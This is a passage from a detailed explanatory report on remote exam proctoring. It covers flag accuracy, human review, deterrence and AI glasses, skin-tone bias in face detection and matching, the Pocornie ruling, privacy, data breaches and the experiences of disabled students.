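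ProctorU had a commercial interest in its announcement because it sells the human proctoring that it recommended instead. In Times Higher Education's *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work*, a ProctorU executive wrote that lecturers have 85 per cent fewer flagged incidents to review when a proctor is involved. That saves lecturers a lot of work, but it makes the exam fairer only if the proctors correctly judge which incidents to dismiss.

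Better evidence on human review comes from Duolingo, which runs an English test that candidates take at home. One of its programs analyses candidates' typing rhythm for signs that they are copying a text instead of composing one. The company estimates that the program flags about 1 per cent of candidates who are not copying. A proctor then watches the recording and should uphold the flag only if there is independent evidence of cheating.

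Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, attached fake alerts to 170 recordings in which the program had found no copying and whose results Duolingo had already certified. The proctors, who did not know about the experiment, rejected only half of the fake alerts. In the other half, they apparently saw something suspicious in the candidate's behaviour. People move their eyes and shift in their chairs during any exam, and a proctor who expects cheating can easily mistake these movements for it.

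Duolingo then removed "irregular typing patterns" from the list of supporting evidence in its instructions and told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw nothing suspicious. In a second experiment with 170 other recordings, proctors rejected 71 per cent of the fake alerts. The clearer instructions are a plausible explanation, but the experiments took place months apart, so something else may have contributed.

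Proctors' decisions also varied with the candidates' nationality. Under the old instructions, proctors rejected 68 per cent of fake alerts about American, Canadian and French candidates, 40 per cent of those about Indians and only 18 per cent of those about Chinese candidates. Under the new instructions, the figures were 87, 58 and 71 per cent. Each group had 30 people or fewer, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between Chinese and Western candidates in the first experiment was too large to attribute to chance. Belzak and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a mismatch between proctors and candidates, since 70 per cent of the proctors came from the Americas or Europe.

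The new instructions also had a drawback, because proctors rejected 13 per cent of the program's real alerts instead of 9 per cent. Nobody knows how many of the candidates in those rejected alerts had cheated.

These rates give a rough idea of what good review could do for the invented exam of 1,000 students. If reviewers dismiss 71 per cent of the 49 wrong flags and 13 per cent of the 10 correct ones, about 14 innocent students and nine cheats remain flagged. Far fewer innocent students are flagged than before the review, but they still outnumber the cheats.

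### Deterrence

Proctoring can also reduce cheating without catching anybody, as long as students think it might catch them. Most of the students at Twente believed that Proctorio would prevent cheating, even though it had caught none of those who cheated. Bergmans and colleagues compared the software to a placebo. In *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), a survey that included 26 educators who used proctoring tools, respondents had more confidence in the tools as a deterrent than as a way to catch cheating. Still, only 11 agreed that the tools reduced cheating, and 11 disagreed.

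Exam scores usually fall when monitoring begins. Topaz and Bahl describe a study that compared scores in two online courses, with 648 students in all, before and after webcam proctoring began. Average scores were 18.6 percentage points lower with proctoring in economics and 13.5 points lower in geography. The scores came from different students in different terms, so cheating may not account for the whole drop.

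An experiment at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain avoided that problem. In January 2021, lecturers randomly assigned 412 students to take an online economics exam with their webcams on or off. The students with webcams on scored about a third of a standard deviation lower. They took as long as the others and skipped about as many questions, which suggests that nerves were not the main cause. The lecturers watched through ordinary video calls, so universities may be able to get much of the deterrent effect without software that analyses students' faces or behaviour.

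Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues ran a randomised trial at a public university in Illinois in 2023. Each of 567 students took one of three midterms in a classroom with a human proctor and the other two without one. They could use their notes and textbook in all three. Scores were 7.8 per cent lower with a proctor, but the drop was concentrated among students who had reported high test anxiety. Treating the whole difference as prevented cheating would therefore overstate the benefit of proctoring, because some honest students do worse when watched.

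The evidence that human supervision deters cheating in exam halls is stronger. Johannes Rincke and colleagues (2024) compared the multiple-choice answers of students sitting next to each other with those of students sitting further apart. Under ordinary supervision, at least 7.7 per cent of neighbouring pairs had copied. Close monitoring eliminated the copying, while asking students to sign an honesty declaration doubled it.

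Studies have produced conflicting results on whether appeals to honesty reduce cheating. *The Effect of An Integrity Statement on Exam Cheating by Accounting Students* (2025), which covers four years of tests in financial accounting classes, reports that an integrity statement at the start of an online exam reduced cheating.

In four randomised field studies with more than 700 university students, researchers at the Ontario Institute for Studies in Education and elsewhere found less cheating when lecturers told students they trusted them and left them unsupervised. Another field study, with 296 students, found significantly more cheating in unsupervised exams, including one in which students had just been told they were trusted. Because these results conflict, a university would be unwise to abandon supervision in an important exam on the basis of the first four studies.

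### AI glasses

In 2026 the debate turned to AI glasses, which look much like ordinary glasses but contain a camera and connect to an AI model. In June, Liu reported in *AI glasses are aiding cheating in exams. Test-obsessed Asia is ground zero* (2026) that students in Asia were using them to cheat. By August, South Korean universities were rewriting their exam rules after a series of cases, according to Jung's *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble to update exam rules* (2026).

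Smart glasses may let a student get help without looking away from the screen, so remote proctoring software that flags students for looking away would miss it. They also work in supervised exam halls, where invigilators cannot simply ban glasses because many students need them to read the paper. The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026) quotes Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of England's exams regulator, Ofqual, as warning that traditional invigilation was not designed for such devices.

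Invigilators do catch some students wearing smart glasses. The University of Auckland penalised a student for wearing them in a test, according to fijivillage's *Uni student penalised after being caught wearing smart glasses in test* (2026). An assessment expert in Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) called the case "the tip of the iceberg" and said banning the technology would not solve the problem. One case is not enough to estimate how many other students go undetected.

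Some exam bodies still trust in-person supervision more than remote proctoring. In March 2026 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a professional body with about 500,000 students, stopped offering remote sittings for its main qualification because of rising misconduct, according to Constructor's *Why remote exams need AI proctoring software in 2026* (2026). Constructor, which sells proctoring software, argues instead that remote exams need more AI. Given Caveon's results in test centres, ACCA's move will probably reduce cheating only if its invigilators watch more closely than most.

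## Do the errors fall more heavily on students with darker skin?

Errors fall more heavily on students with darker skin in some products and some conditions. In a study of real exams from 2020, automated proctoring software gave students with darker skin about five times as many flags as students with lighter skin. Results from tests of face matching are more mixed and depend heavily on the quality of the photographs. Most of this evidence is several years old, and suppliers have improved their software since.

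### Flags at the University of Louisville

In autumn 2020 the University of Louisville in Kentucky mainly used Respondus Monitor for automated proctoring. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes, Asif and colleagues, 2022) examined the reports that lecturers there received about 357 students from one exam in each of four large science and technology courses.

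To measure skin tone, a researcher compared the photograph each student took at the start of the exam with a version of the Fitzpatrick scale, a chart that sorts skin into six types. A second researcher separately classified 40 of the photographs. The two chose the same type only 47 per cent of the time, although they were almost always within one type of each other. Yoder-Himes and colleagues therefore merged the six types into three groups.

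| Average per student | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags of all kinds | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

"Missing from frame" flags make up about four-fifths of the gap between the darker and lighter groups, so face detection is probably the main cause. The software also gave students with darker skin a medium or high review priority more often. When the researchers compared students by race instead of skin tone, the only significant differences were between Black and white students.

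One student with many flags can distort the average of a group of 41. A student in the study got 57 flags, which would raise the average of a group that size by 1.4. But the researchers used statistical tests based on ranks, so a few extreme cases could not have produced the result on their own.

The study's abstract highlights women with the darkest skin, who got 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin and 4.4 times as many as women with medium skin. But the study had only 24 of these women and 17 men with darker skin, so comparisons between the two groups are unreliable. On average, the software detected the women's and men's faces for about the same share of the exam, 78 and 81 per cent. The women also had more flags for lost internet connections, which may explain some of their total. Among all students, women got no more flags than men.

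Yoder-Himes and colleagues then watched recordings from 298 of the exams to see whether the students' behaviour could explain the flags. They saw possible cheating in 12 recordings, none of them of Black students, and found no significant difference between the groups in cheating, noise or leaving the picture. The software had given eight of those 12 recordings a low priority, so its ranking was also a poor guide to cheating. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to have a light behind or beside them, which makes a face harder to detect, but the direction of the light did not predict flags across all students.

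The researchers showed that students were flagged unequally and that cheating was an unlikely explanation. They noted whether a student had left the picture at any point, but they did not count how often or compare individual flags with the video, so they did not establish how many of the flags were wrong.

The study also covers only one product, as it was in 2020. Students with slow connections are often missing from the data because they had no recording. Unequal flags do not necessarily lead to unequal punishment. In the cheating cases that Louisville's lecturers formally reported, the software was never the main evidence and was supporting evidence in only three. Lecturers' anecdotes suggest that they often relied on the software in cases they did not report.

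### Respondus's own tests

Respondus published a test of the same product, *Algorithm Fairness and Respondus Monitor Proctoring* (Klum and Smetters, 2022). The test used 45,186 videos of 3,011 paid participants answering questions on camera. Meta had released the videos for research, with labels for skin type and lighting. The software flagged a missing face 126 times. Respondus staff checked every case, which nobody had done at Louisville, and counted 92 as errors, or about one for every 500 videos.

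In normal light, no skin type had a higher error rate than all the others. In dark videos, people with the darkest skin type had significantly more errors. Klum and Smetters point out that the effect disappears when they control for lighting. But the software still puts darker-skinned students at a disadvantage if poor light causes more wrong flags for them than for lighter-skinned classmates in the same light.

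Respondus repeated the test in 2025 and found only 18 errors, too few to compare the groups. The company concluded that better software had made fairness "a footnote rather than a headline". That view would be reasonable if the error rate in exams were close to the rate in this test, because even if people with the darkest skin had ten times the average rate, the software would wrongly flag only about one in 250 of their videos.

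But the videos are a poor substitute for exams. At Louisville, even students with lighter skin got 0.83 "missing" flags per exam, roughly 300 times the rate in Respondus's 2022 test. Better software and the length of the recordings may explain some of the difference. People talking to a camera also tend to look at it, whereas students taking exams look down to write or, as Klum and Smetters acknowledge, rest their heads on their hands. Independent researchers do not seem to have published a comparable test of any current proctoring product in real exams.

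### Login failures in law exams

The best-known complaints about face matching in exams came from American law students. In 2020 Areeb Khan tried to log in to a practice bar exam on Examplify, the ExamSoft product whose face matching is described above. He got a message that the software could not identify his face because of poor lighting. He added lights and tried his bathroom, the brightest room in his New York apartment, but still could not log in. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* reports that he spent days dealing with customer service before he could.

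Khan suspected that his dark skin was the cause. ExamSoft said its identity checks were "non-biased". Nobody tested whether a lighter-skinned student could have logged in from the same bathroom, so we can't tell from his experience whether skin color was the cause. His case does show that moving to a brighter room doesn't always solve the problem.

Gabe Teninbaum, a professor at Suffolk University Law School, later wrote a report on ExamID, the ExamSoft feature that compares a student's face with a stored picture before the exam. He described it as error-prone and linked it to cases in which students of colour could not get into their exams on time. He proposed that law schools either use one generic reference image for everyone or check students' identities after the exam, by hand if necessary. ExamSoft made the delayed check its default, according to Biometric Update's *Report alleges bias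 in ExamSoft facial recognition feature, proposes improvements*. The company also gave students control over their reference images and let them try the check before exam day. These changes help any student the software fails to recognise, whatever the reason.

Burgess and colleagues also broke down the false non-matches by race in their tests of face-api.js (the program in Examplify) and four other programs. They acknowledge that performance is more closely related to skin tone than to race, but their large photograph collections had labels only for race. The table shows the false non-matches for face-api.js.

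| Photographs | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government photographs (MORPH-II) | 0.57% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | no data |
| Everyday photographs (LFWA+) | 23% | 22% | 18% | no data | 21% |
| Photographs from the web (VGGFace2) | 20% | 13% | 14% | no data | 11% |

The program rejected Black people about half as often as white people on the government photographs, about one and a half times as often on the web photographs, and almost equally often on the third collection. Two of the other programs, Facenet and ArcFace, also rejected Black people less often than white people on the government photographs and more often on the web photographs. OpenFace rejected Black people more often on both collections, and VGG-Face rejected them less often on both.

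Face matching software therefore does not always reject Black students more often. Picture quality probably explains much of the reversal, since officials control the light and the pose when they take a photograph, while people who post pictures on the web do not. A webcam picture taken during an exam is more like a picture posted on the web.

Characteristics other than dark skin are also associated with more rejections. On the government photographs, ArcFace rejected 23 per cent of Asian people, compared with 13 per cent of white people and 11 per cent of Black people.

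### False matches do not lock students out

The most widely known figures on bias in face recognition come from NIST, the US standards institute. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 programs on more than 18 million government photographs. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. However, several programs developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces.

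A false match lets the wrong person in, so the 100-fold difference in false match rates does not mean the software is 100 times as likely to lock an African student out of her exam. A student is locked out when the software fails to detect her face or fails to match it to her own photo (a false non-match). False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three.

A program can even make more of one error and fewer of the other for the same group. Suppose one trained on too few African faces gives high similarity scores to pairs of different African women. If the match threshold is the same for everyone, the program will accept more impostors from this group. It might still give a genuine African student a high score against her own picture, so she would have no trouble logging in. A similar pattern appeared with the American police photographs in the NIST test,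 where false matches were more common for African Americans than for white people, but false non-matches were rare for both.

A high false match rate is still a problem. In an exam, it makes it easier for a stand-in to replace a student from the same part of the world, which is unfair to honest students. In policing, it can put an innocent person in jail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests involving mistaken face recognition in the United States by March 2026. Those cases are good evidence about police searches, but they don't show that the same software locks students out.

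Grother and colleagues also complain that critics confuse face recognition with software that guesses whether a face is male or female. The critics often cite two studies that found poor results for Black women, but those studies tested the guessing software, which does not compare faces.

The NIST report's comparison of good and bad photographs is its most relevant part for locked-out students. In the police photographs, which use a standard set-up, Black and white Americans had the lowest false non-match rates, while Asian people and American Indians had higher ones. In lower-quality pictures from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Burgess and colleagues found broadly the same pattern.

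NIST's online *FRTE Demographics*, whose summary tables date from March 2025, lists each program's best and worst error rates across groups and the ratio between them, separately for false matches and false non-matches. NIST explains that underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, or overexposed pictures of fair-skinned people, increase false non-matches. A badly angled camera can also increase them for very tall or short people. False match rates, however, can differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent.

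If a supplier names the program it uses, a university may be able to look it up in these tables. The false non-match figures are the relevant ones for lockouts. They come from comparing medium-quality airport pictures with good portraits, which is closer to a webcam check than comparing two police photographs would be. But the tables measure matching, so they can't show whether a proctoring product that only detects faces will find a particular student's face.

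Newer programs also make fewer mistakes overall. In a recent presentation, Grother showed that one company's false non-matches fell between 2017 and 2026, and warned about the risk of continuing to use old programs. A university could buy a new exam platform that still uses an old face matching program.

### Robin Pocornie's complaint against VU Amsterdam

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took her exams at home in the 2020–21 academic year. The university used Proctorio, which had to detect a face through the webcam before it showed the exam questions. Pocornie said she often got messages such as "face not found" or "room too dark". Several times, the software shut her out during an exam and she had to log in again. It worked when she shone a lamp directly on her face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Cheating algorithm did not discriminate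 against black student* (2023).

She complained to the university, which denied any discrimination. With the support of the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group, she took her case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a public body that rules on discrimination complaints. According to Erasmus Magazine, its rulings are not binding, and it can't impose fines or award damages.

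In an interim ruling in December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Pocornie had presented enough facts to create a presumption of discrimination, which it said nobody had done before in a case about an algorithm. According to the Institute's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), the decision rested on academic research finding that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin, and on both sides' agreement that the software had sometimes caused Pocornie trouble. European case law allowed her to rely on more general evidence because she had no effective way to examine the software herself.

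The university therefore had to prove that the software had not discriminated. Proctorio had told the university that an outside investigation found no sign of discrimination, but the investigation was not public. The university also had login records, but it had not properly compared Pocornie's with those of other students. The Institute gave it ten weeks to provide stronger evidence.

VU Amsterdam then submitted a statistical analysis by one of its own professors. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom examined the analysis for Pocornie's side and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination (Bits of Freedom, *Monthly update on human rights & tech*, 2023).

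In its final decision on 17 October 2023, the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie by using the software. It accepted that she had not had more problems than other students. It found that one slow login and a restart had other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. But it added that Proctorio or similar software might discriminate in other situations, according to Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023).

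Pocornie won on a different point. The university had taken seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Ad Valvas' *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*. The university apologised, but its statement, VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), describes the finding much more mildly, acknowledging only that it did not handle the complaint "with sufficient care".

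Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper, also reports that the Institute did not blame VU Amsterdam for failing to test the software for discrimination before using it. The university was under pressure because of the pandemic and had relied on information from Proctorio. A university buying proctoring software today would find it harder to use that excuse.

### What the case establishes about Proctorio

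In its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio says the university's investigation covered 15 exams and found that Pocornie got into each within a minute, apart from one two-minute delay. That time, she told a support agent that her glasses were the problem, and she got in after adjusting or removing them. Proctorio accepts that its face detection depends on lighting, but says this is true for everyone. It also says an outside audit found no significant bias.

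The chat record is good evidence about that one login. The other 14 logins are less reassuring than they look, because login times show how long the check took but not what Pocornie had to do to pass it. If she had learned to shine a lamp in her face before each exam, the software would have let her in quickly and the records would look normal. After the ruling, Pocornie complained that she had needed a light in her face during exams and her white classmates had not, Times Higher Education reported.

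One student's records also can't show much about a whole product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software delays dark-skinned students in 10 per cent of their exams and everyone else in 5 per cent. Over 15 exams, a dark-skinned student would have a 55 per cent chance of at most one delay, and any other student would have an 83 per cent chance. Pocornie's record of one delay is plausible at either rate, so it could not show whether the software was twice as likely to delay dark-skinned students.

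The Institute had to decide only whether the university had discriminated against Pocornie, and the login data were relevant to that question. Its decision does not establish that Proctorio works equally well for everyone. The interim ruling does not establish that it works less well for some people either, because a presumption only determines who has to provide the evidence. Critics of proctoring sometimes cite only the interim ruling of December 2022, and a supplier could just as easily cite only the final decision of October 2023.

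In 2021 Lucy Satheesan, a student and software researcher, looked at the code of Proctorio's browser extension and found that its face detection files had the same names as those in OpenCV, a free collection of image software. She tested OpenCV's face detection models, and they missed more than half of the Black faces, according to Motherboard's *Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*.

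Proctorio later confirmed that it used OpenCV. Its *Setting the Record Straight* (2023) explains that it had chosen OpenCV ten years earlier as the most lightweight option for the method it wanted. That method looks for patterns of light and dark areas typical of a face, so it would struggle when a dark face has little contrast with a dark room. Newer methods based on neural networks are generally better.

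Proctorio strongly disputes Satheesan's test. In another post with the same main title, *Setting the Record Straight*, it objects that her pictures were not taken with webcams and came from FairFace, a collection that includes children, cartoons, side views and people hiding their faces. This is a fair objection to using her figure as an error rate for exams, but a less convincing answer to the charge of bias, because difficult pictures would make the software miss more faces of every colour. They would explain a gap between Black and white faces only if the pictures of Black people were more difficult, or if the software performed worse on difficult pictures of dark skin. Satheesan's supporters are worried about the second possibility.

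### What an independent audit would need

Proctorio says outside auditors have examined its software since 2019 and have "found no measurable bias". It offers the audit reports to current and prospective partners, which may help a university decide whether to buy the product, but the offer does not include students who want to challenge the software.

A finding of "no measurable bias" is more reassuring the smaller the bias the audit could have detected. Suppose the software fails to find the faces of 2 per cent of lighter-skinned students and 4 per cent of darker-skinned ones. An auditor would need about 1,100 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At Louisville, the darker-skinned group had 41 students. Most universities could not supply enough students from a few exams, so the auditor would need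 data from several universities or from the supplier.

The auditor would also need a record of every login attempt, including the failed ones. Completed exams leave out the students who never got in, who are the ones the software has harmed most. For each attempt, she would need the picture as well as the result, so that she could check whether the face was visible and how well it was lit. Without the pictures, she could count the flags but couldn't tell which were errors. Ideally, she would also ask students what they had done to pass the check, because she couldn't tell from a picture of a well-lit face that the student had to buy a lamp.

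She would also need to know the software's version and settings and, for face matching, the similarity scores and match threshold. Grother and colleagues recommend reporting both false matches and false non-matches for each group at the threshold in use, and testing programs on the kind of pictures they will handle. An average across all students could hide a high error rate for a small group.

Skin tone is the hardest item to collect. Universities do not usually record it, race is a crude substitute, and trained researchers can disagree about the skin tone in a photograph, as the two at Louisville often did. Having several people classify each picture would help. But the auditor would need a file of students' faces, bedrooms and skin types, and many students would be reluctant to provide this information. Respondus says it can't share its exam recordings with outside researchers because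 of privacy.

Its test avoids some of these difficulties because the videos are public, so other people can look at them, and Respondus has published frames from every event its software registered. An auditor could also use public videos, so that outsiders could check that part of the audit, and then examine real exam recordings in confidence to see whether they show the same results.

Some independent audits involve no new tests. *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (Brown, 2024) describes an audit by BABL AI for HackerRank, a company that sells online coding tests. The auditors checked HackerRank's claims about its own bias testing, along with the supporting documents. An audit like this can catch a company that misreports its results, but it may miss a bias that the company's own tests were not designed to find.

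## What does monitoring cost students who are never accused of cheating?

Students who are never flagged still give up some privacy, and some find the exam more stressful or can't take it under the monitoring rules. Few students can refuse to be monitored. In a late 2020 survey of 102 people in the United States who had taken remotely proctored exams, 97 per cent had taken one because their lecturer, their university or a testing body required it (Balash, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Examining the Examiners*).

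### What the services record and who can watch

The university's settings largely determine what a proctoring service records. According to Proctorio's *Privacy Notice* (2026), a university can record the student's face, voice, screen and web traffic, and can require a scan of the room or repeated scans of the desk. If a lecturer who uses Respondus Monitor asks for photo ID, Respondus (2026) stores the picture on its server, and the picture may show a passport number, a home address or the student's national origin. Meazure Learning (2026), the group that includes ProctorU, collects facial and typing biometrics. It may also process medical records and marriage licences if a client needs them to decide who is eligible for an exam.

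The companies differ in who can watch the recordings. Proctorio encrypts them so that only people the university has approved can open them, which would also help if a hacker copied the files. Respondus staff may view recordings for reasons that include fixing technical problems and improving the product, and lecturers can download copies. Both products let lecturers watch their own students, so encryption does little for a student who mainly worries about her lecturer seeing her bedroom.

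Proctorio has long emphasised that it detects faces without matching them. Its October 2026 notice describes an optional feature, Continuity Check, that measures the positions of the student's eyes and mouth at the start of the exam and periodically compares the face on camera with those measurements. The measurements are biometric data as defined above, because the software uses them to confirm that the same person is present. Proctorio says it "does not collect biometric data" because the measurements exist only in the memory of the student's computer and disappear when the exam ends. Not storing them does protect students, and Respondus Monitor handles its face measurements in a similar way.

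In one of Proctorio's identity checks, an outside company compares a selfie with the student's ID, makes its own biometric record of the face and may keep biometric data for its own fraud prevention.

Monitoring software can also stay on a student's computer after the exam. Balash and colleagues examined eight browser extensions and found that Honorlock's could become active on any page with "courses" and then "quizzes" in its address, even when the student wasn't taking an exam. An active extension isn't necessarily recording the page, but students may not know that. Fewer than half of the respondents who had installed an extension removed or disabled it afterwards.

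### What a room scan reveals

In an exam hall, an invigilator sees a student and her desk. A room scan shows much more, and Mita notes in *AI Proctoring* that some products require it to cover a full 360 degrees. The recording may include medicines, religious objects, a partner's clothes or damp on the walls, none of which has anything to do with the exam. Whether a university may lawfully require a scan depends on the country.

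Students disagree about who they least want to see their rooms. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) describes the proctoring experiences of 16 disabled students. Their home or room was what they most often wanted to keep private. One didn't want her professor to see her room, while another objected to being watched at home by a stranger she couldn't see. Two parents were more worried about their children, who had not agreed to be on camera.

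Other students are untroubled. In the survey by Balash and colleagues, 19 per cent volunteered that they had no privacy concerns, although 52 per cent thought online proctoring was too invasive. Respondents were generally more comfortable with a live proctor than with webcam, screen or microphone recording, though Mita suggests that some students may find software less "creepy" than a live person watching them. Live proctoring without a recording leaves nothing to store or steal, but many services record live sessions too.

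### How long recordings last

Grand Valley State University in Michigan has agreed with Respondus to keep exam recordings for five years, according to GVSU's *Student Privacy and Security*. A recording from the first term of a four-year degree would still exist after the student graduated. An earlier Respondus notice, *Additional Privacy Information*, also set a default of five years, although universities could ask for a shorter period. Under the company's 2026 notice, the university chooses the period and there is no default.

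Other services delete recordings sooner. ProctorU deletes them after one year unless the university asks for a shorter period. Honorlock may keep them for six months to a year, according to the University of Missouri System's *Remove information from Honorlock* (2026), which advises students who request earlier deletion to get written confirmation. Proctorio keeps recordings for as long as the university instructs.

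Universities need to keep recordings long enough to hear appeals, and a student who contests an accusation may need the video as much as the university does. But most students have nothing to appeal, so this is a poor reason to keep every recording for five years.

### Breaches at proctoring companies

Old data can still do harm when a company loses control of it. In June 2020 hackers took about 444,000 user records from ProctorU, containing names, email and home addresses, phone numbers and scrambled passwords, according to *ProctorU* (2020), an entry on the breach-tracking website Have I Been Pwned. *ProctorU* (2020) reports that the data came from registrations before March 2015, so all of it was more than five years old. The company told the affected universities but not the individual test-takers, some of whom had probably forgotten they had an account.

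In October 2020 somebody broke into the systems of Proctortrack, another proctoring service. Proctortrack went offline the next day, which led to last-minute exam cancellations, according to Biometric Update's *Data breach stirs new university protests about proctoring apps*. Reports conflict about what the intruder took. An outside audit concluded that no customer data had been breached, according to Security Magazine's *Proctortrack resumes service following independent cybersecurity audit after security breach* (2020). But Privacy International's *Proctoring company data leak raises concerns*, summarising a Consumer Reports investigation, says that the names and email addresses of more than 150 students leaked.

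Proctortrack's source code also leaked, and Consumer Reports found what looked like serious weaknesses in how Verificient protected students' videos and face data. The company disputes this. Verificient's *Privacy Policy* (2024) lists room scans, face data and optional knuckle or voice scans among the information Proctortrack may collect.

Neither breach is known to have exposed exam recordings or biometric data. But according to Ad Valvas, the Dutch security company Computest found in June 2021 that criminals could have used a flaw in Proctorio's software to record students through their webcams and get into their email and payment accounts. Proctorio acknowledges in *Security in an Unsecured World* that the attack worked, but says it fixed the flaw within a week and that only the researchers had ever exploited it.

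A hacker who took over a lecturer's account on a university's learning platform could probably watch exam recordings as well as read grades, without attacking the proctoring company. Lecturers at Grand Valley State open exam recordings through the university's learning platform, and such platforms store Proctorio's decryption keys. Canvas, one of the largest learning platforms, went down during a cyberattack in May 2026, just as students were preparing for final exams, according to Fortune's *Student hackers get revenge on final exams* (2026).

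Have I Been Pwned advises people affected by the ProctorU breach to change their passwords. A student can also replace a passport, but not her face. Anyone who obtains an exam video can measure the face again, so how long the university keeps the video matters more than whether it deletes the face measurements after each exam.

Many students' faces are already on social media, so a leaked photo alone may add little risk. A leaked file that links the face to a passport, a voice and the inside of a home would be much more useful to a fraudster.

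### Anxiety and exam performance

Many students find monitored exams stressful, but it is harder to show that monitoring lowers their marks. In the survey by Balash and colleagues, a quarter of respondents described being monitored as a negative experience and 18 per cent as a positive one. Twelve per cent mentioned distraction or stress that hurt their performance. The respondents, recruited through Reddit and a paid survey site, were reporting their own impressions.

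Some students divide their attention between the questions and their own behaviour. A candidate in the study *Remote versus on-site proctored exam* described constantly having to remember not to look up or to the side. The student who sued over Erfurt's exams was similarly afraid to move her head. But other candidates in the study found the software reassuring, because somebody could step in if there was a technical problem.

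If self-monitoring uses up attention, it should lower scores, perhaps most among students who are already anxious. Balash and colleagues cite a study by Woldeab and Brothen that fits this explanation. In that study, among students prone to test anxiety, stress during the exam was more closely associated with poor results when the exam was proctored online. This is only a correlation, and students may have become stressed because they were struggling with the questions.

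Average scores don't settle the question either. Balash and colleagues also cite Daffin and Jones, who found that scores in online psychology exams were generally 10 to 20 per cent higher without proctoring. Either less stress or more cheating would produce that result. Two other studies that Balash and colleagues cite found little or no difference.

The two randomised experiments described above are better evidence, but their results differ on the role of anxiety. The drop in scores was concentrated among anxious students in Illinois, whereas anxiety did not seem to be the main cause in Spain. Neither experiment used automated proctoring, so neither tested whether fear of automated flags makes honest students do worse.

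Not all students find monitoring stressful. *Medical Students’ Perspectives on Online Proctoring During Remote Digital Progress Test* reports that medical students generally did not have a negative attitude towards online proctoring. An overall result like this can hide a minority who find proctoring very hard, and some of the most detailed evidence about such a minority comes from disabled students.

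### What disabled students describe

Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 students at American colleges and universities, recruiting some at their own university and the rest through a paid research site. All had official disability accommodations for exams, such as extra time, and had taken a monitored exam in the previous two years. The exams ranged from tests with only a browser lock to tests with a live proctor, and some students took them at testing centres. The researchers interviewed each student on Zoom, then labelled passages in the transcripts and gradually grouped them into themes, a method called reflexive thematic analysis.

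Movement was a common problem. Some autistic people and people with ADHD make repeated movements or sounds, known as stimming, which can help them cope with stress. One student with ADHD tried to sit still and look straight ahead, but her hands flapped and her feet moved. She worried about what the people watching would think, which made her more anxious and the movements harder to control. Another student had been flagged for stimming and for moving out of the camera's view, and feared that involuntary movements would affect his result.

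Assistive tools can trigger flags too. A student with poor eyesight used a screen magnifier and leaned towards the screen to read. A live proctor ended her exam partway through because she had reached the maximum number of flags. When she explained why she was moving, the proctor replied that this was the procedure. She was allowed to retake the exam, and a more lenient proctor flagged her less often. For other students, the proctoring software interrupted or blocked dictation software or programs that read text from images.

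Some of the worst experiences involved needing a break. One student needed to change a wet incontinence pad but couldn't find a way to contact the proctor, so she finished the exam without changing it. Another got up to fetch painkillers and explained aloud to the camera what she was doing, hoping somebody would listen. She sometimes also emailed her lecturer. A classroom invigilator could have dealt with either situation in a few seconds.

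Students who were given extra time sometimes lost part of it to technical faults. Seven of the 16 students said that anxiety or the effort of controlling their behaviour made it harder to concentrate. One rushed through exams to get away from the camera. Another hurried so that her lecturer would have fewer flags and less video to review, which defeats the purpose of extra time.

Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are. Most of the students had test anxiety regardless of the monitoring, and the interviews can't separate that anxiety from any the monitoring caused. The researchers also didn't compare the students' flags with those of non-disabled classmates. But the study identifies specific conflicts that a university can fix. For example, one student told her disability office that she couldn't concentrate while somebody watched her, and it arranged for her to take exams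 without video monitoring.

### Religious dress, shared homes and old computers

Religious dress can conflict with face checks, although there is less evidence of this than of problems related to disability. Proctorio's Continuity Check uses the positions of the eyes and mouth, so it can't work as designed for a student whose veil covers her mouth. Proctorio lets universities exempt individual students, but the student has to know about the feature and ask. A headscarf that leaves the face uncovered should cause fewer problems, though Respondus warns that baseball caps can make detection less reliable.

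A check that works may still be unacceptable to the student. In an exam hall, a female invigilator can look at a veiled student's face in private. A webcam picture stays on file, and a man may review it later. A woman who covers her hair only in front of men outside her family has to cover it at home for a recorded exam. If she lives with her sister, a room scan could also record the sister uncovered.

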